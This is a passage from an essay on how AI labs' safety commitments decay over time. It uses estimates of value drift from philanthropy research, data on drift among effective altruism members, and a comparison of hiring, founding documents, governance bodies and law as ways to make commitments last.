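One of his cases does resemble the labs. Medieval religious orders often began with vows of poverty and had palaces 200 years later. Reformers then broke away to restore the original simplicity, but the order kept the money. Anthropic's founders likewise left OpenAI with their commitments but without its computers, brand or investors.

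Trammell also found drift hard to identify. A charity founded centuries ago for poor Scots in London still exists, but it is unclear whether its founder cared about Scots in particular or about what was then a pressing problem. If he cared about the problem, a charity that keeps serving Scots may have drifted further from his purpose than one that changed its rules.

Researcher Michael Dickens treats value drift as one part of the discount rate, the rate at which a donor should mark down money spent in the future. *Reverse-Engineering the Philanthropic Discount Rate* lists three reasons why resources might become worthless to the donor: existential catastrophe, confiscation and value drift. Dickens first estimated each separately, putting value drift at 0.5% a year for institutions, following Trammell, and about 10% a year for individuals. The combined rate for institutions was between 0.5%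 and 2.3%, not counting changes in the opportunities to do good.

None of this includes plain impatience, which is caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021, revised 2024) cites a survey of donors in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Of the 377 people who answered a question about impatience, 44% reported none and 10% reported a rate of 5% a year or more. A longtermist with no impatience has no reason to value a lab's safety rule less in 2060 than in 2030, except that the rule may no longer exist.

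### How quickly committed people drift

The 10% figure for individuals comes from small, informal counts of people in the same movement. One long-standing member looked up 38 contacts after five years, and others checked old guest lists, staff lists and survey totals. The half-lives in the table assume a constant loss rate.

| Group | People | Period | Share lost | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
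| Contacts who gave about half their income or an equivalent effort | 16 | 5 years | 44% cut back | 6 years |
| Contacts who gave about a tenth | 22 | 5 years | 64% cut back | 3 years |
| People who took the movement's 2014 survey | About 1,500 | 4 years | About 40% | 5 years |
| Guests at a 2014 weekend retreat | 69 | 6 years | 14% dropped out | 27 years |
| Early team of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 17 | 9 years | 18% dropped out | 32 years |

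The definition of "lost" explains much of the spread. Seven of the 16 most generous contacts cut back, but only about two seem to have dropped out entirely. Counting only those two as lost would raise the group's half-life from 6 years to about 26. The survey row is the crudest because it compares the 1,500 with the 885 people who said in 2018 that they had joined by 2014, and someone may skip a questionnaire without losing interest.

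More involved people also seem to drift less. Only one of the 24 speakers at the retreat had dropped out after six years, compared with a fifth of the other guests. Drift seems to be faster in the early years, when people leave university, move or start families, so extrapolating from someone's first five years would overstate their later drift.

These figures measure individual drift, so they are not a baseline for the decay of a lab's commitment, which is a change in what the company does. The two can move in opposite directions. Jan Leike left OpenAI to continue the same research at Anthropic, so his own drift was zero. If he had stopped caring about safety and kept his job, a count of departures would have shown no loss.

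Individual drift also averages out across a community. If 38 people drift for 38 different reasons, a community that replaces them stays roughly the same. A company's drift doesn't average out this way, because a lab has only one scaling policy and a few executives can quickly replace it. But a company can train people and pay them to follow a procedure, so it can keep a commitment that none of its current staff held when they joined, as the two Zeiss firms did.

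### Hiring, documents, governance bodies and law

A donor or adviser can try to shape a lab through its people, its founding documents, the bodies that oversee it or the law outside it. These routes differ greatly in how much of their effect would last after the people involved leave.

Hiring is the most flexible option, because a committed researcher can respond to dangers that nobody foresaw, but its effect also fades the fastest. The researcher may leave, at a rate of roughly 0.20 a year for ordinary OpenAI staff, or may stay and stop caring, at about 0.11 if Dickens's 10% a year applies. Together these rates give a half-life of just over two years. If departing or disillusioned researchers hand their role to equally committed successors 80% of the time, the loss rate falls to a fifth and the half-life rises to about 11 years. Training successors is therefore probably the best use of an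 early hire, though its effect won't appear in any count of resignations.

A founding document usually applies until someone replaces it or stops obeying it, rather than fading gradually as a team does when members leave. Who can replace it therefore matters more than how well it is written. Anthropic wrote its own scaling policy and could drop the promise to pause without asking anyone's permission.

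Drafters also have to choose how precise to be. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, planned to legally fix the objective of its long-term fund and wanted that objective to be purely moral, to leave room for new insights. Its starting idea was "to provide maximum benefit to all sentient beings". Such a purpose will hardly ever go out of date, but a court would struggle to find that anyone had breached it. OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity has the same weakness. The charity for poor Scots has a purpose clear enough to enforce, but it may no longer be the most useful one.

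A governance body can interpret a vague purpose as circumstances change. According to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, Founders Pledge launched the fund with $1 million, as a trust under a committee of experts on the timing of giving, and planned to make it a separate charity later. Its earlier report, *Investing to give*, suggested legally requiring such a fund to pay its money out to charities, so that later managers couldn't keep it. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode with MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson, discusses a stronger version, in which donors irrevocably hand control to independent foundations bound by a constitution.

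These safeguards work better for a fund, whose main asset is money, than for a lab, which depends on staff who can resign. OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Sam Altman, but employees got the decision reversed within days by threatening to leave. The board survived with different directors. A governance body can lock in a lab's commitments only if the people and investors it oversees can't take most of the company's value elsewhere.

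Commitments backed by outside law are the hardest for a lab to undo. A future chief executive of OpenAI could close a team with a memo, but she couldn't cancel the company's 2025 agreement with two attorneys general. Trammell suggested that a long-lived fund might pay legal scholars to make it easier for people to sue if its managers abandon its purpose. Wiblin told him a story, which Wiblin hadn't checked, about how far courts may go to enforce a charity's purpose. A charity for war widows in one English village had almost none left and asked to help the village's other poor people, but the court told it to look harder for widows.

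Law can weaken too, because officials have to enforce it and labs lobby to change it, as Anthropic did with its draft federal bill. No major legal duty on a lab's safety is old enough to show how long such duties last. But the formula shows why even a weak law might be worth pursuing. Suppose a hire at first does ten units of good a year, and this effect fades to nothing with a half-life of just over two years. Suppose a law at first does one unit a year, and half of its effect fades with a half-life of three years while the other half lasts for 50 years. In total, the hire does about 33 units of good and the law about 27. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a law with a tenth of a hire's initial effect can do almost as much good.

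### If the decisive years are near

Shaping a lab early may be worthwhile even if none of the influence lasts permanently. On the Value Lock-In view, what matters is the lab's values when the technology arrives, because those values may then persist however fast the lab was losing its commitment before. An influence that halves every three years keeps 63% of its strength after two years, 31% after five and 10% after ten. If it halves every year, it keeps 25%, 3% and 0.1% over the same periods.

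So a fast-fading influence may be enough if the decisive years are close, but this favours acting shortly before those years over acting at the founding. Suppose a donor can act now or eight years from now, just before the decisive moment. If influence has a half-life of three years, acting now is better only if the lab is at least 6.3 times easier to shape today. The threshold is 1.7 times for a half-life of ten years and 256 times for a half-life of one year. The early plasticity MacAskill describes therefore has to be very strong to justify early action at a lab where influence fades quickly, unless the early influence goes into something that doesn't fade, such as the right to appoint directors.

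Forethought reaches a similar conclusion about money. MacAskill and Davidson discuss the case for holding most philanthropic funds until an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. They expect investments to earn extraordinary returns in the meantime, and cheap AI labour to remove the difficulty of hiring people. They also consider drift while the money is held, and think small donors have much less reason to wait. MacAskill worries that the argument might fail if spending well requires slow learning in the real world. A donor who wants to influence a lab's conduct during the explosion may need relationships and expertise that take years to build.

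The loss rate may also rise as the decisive moment approaches, as OpenAI's withdrawn promise to assist a rival suggests. Commercial pressure will probably be strongest then, so less influence may survive than a constant rate implies. Anyone who expects that moment soon is also relying on a forecast that could be wrong. If it comes in ten years instead of two, an influence with a half-life of three years will have about a sixth of the strength its backers planned on.
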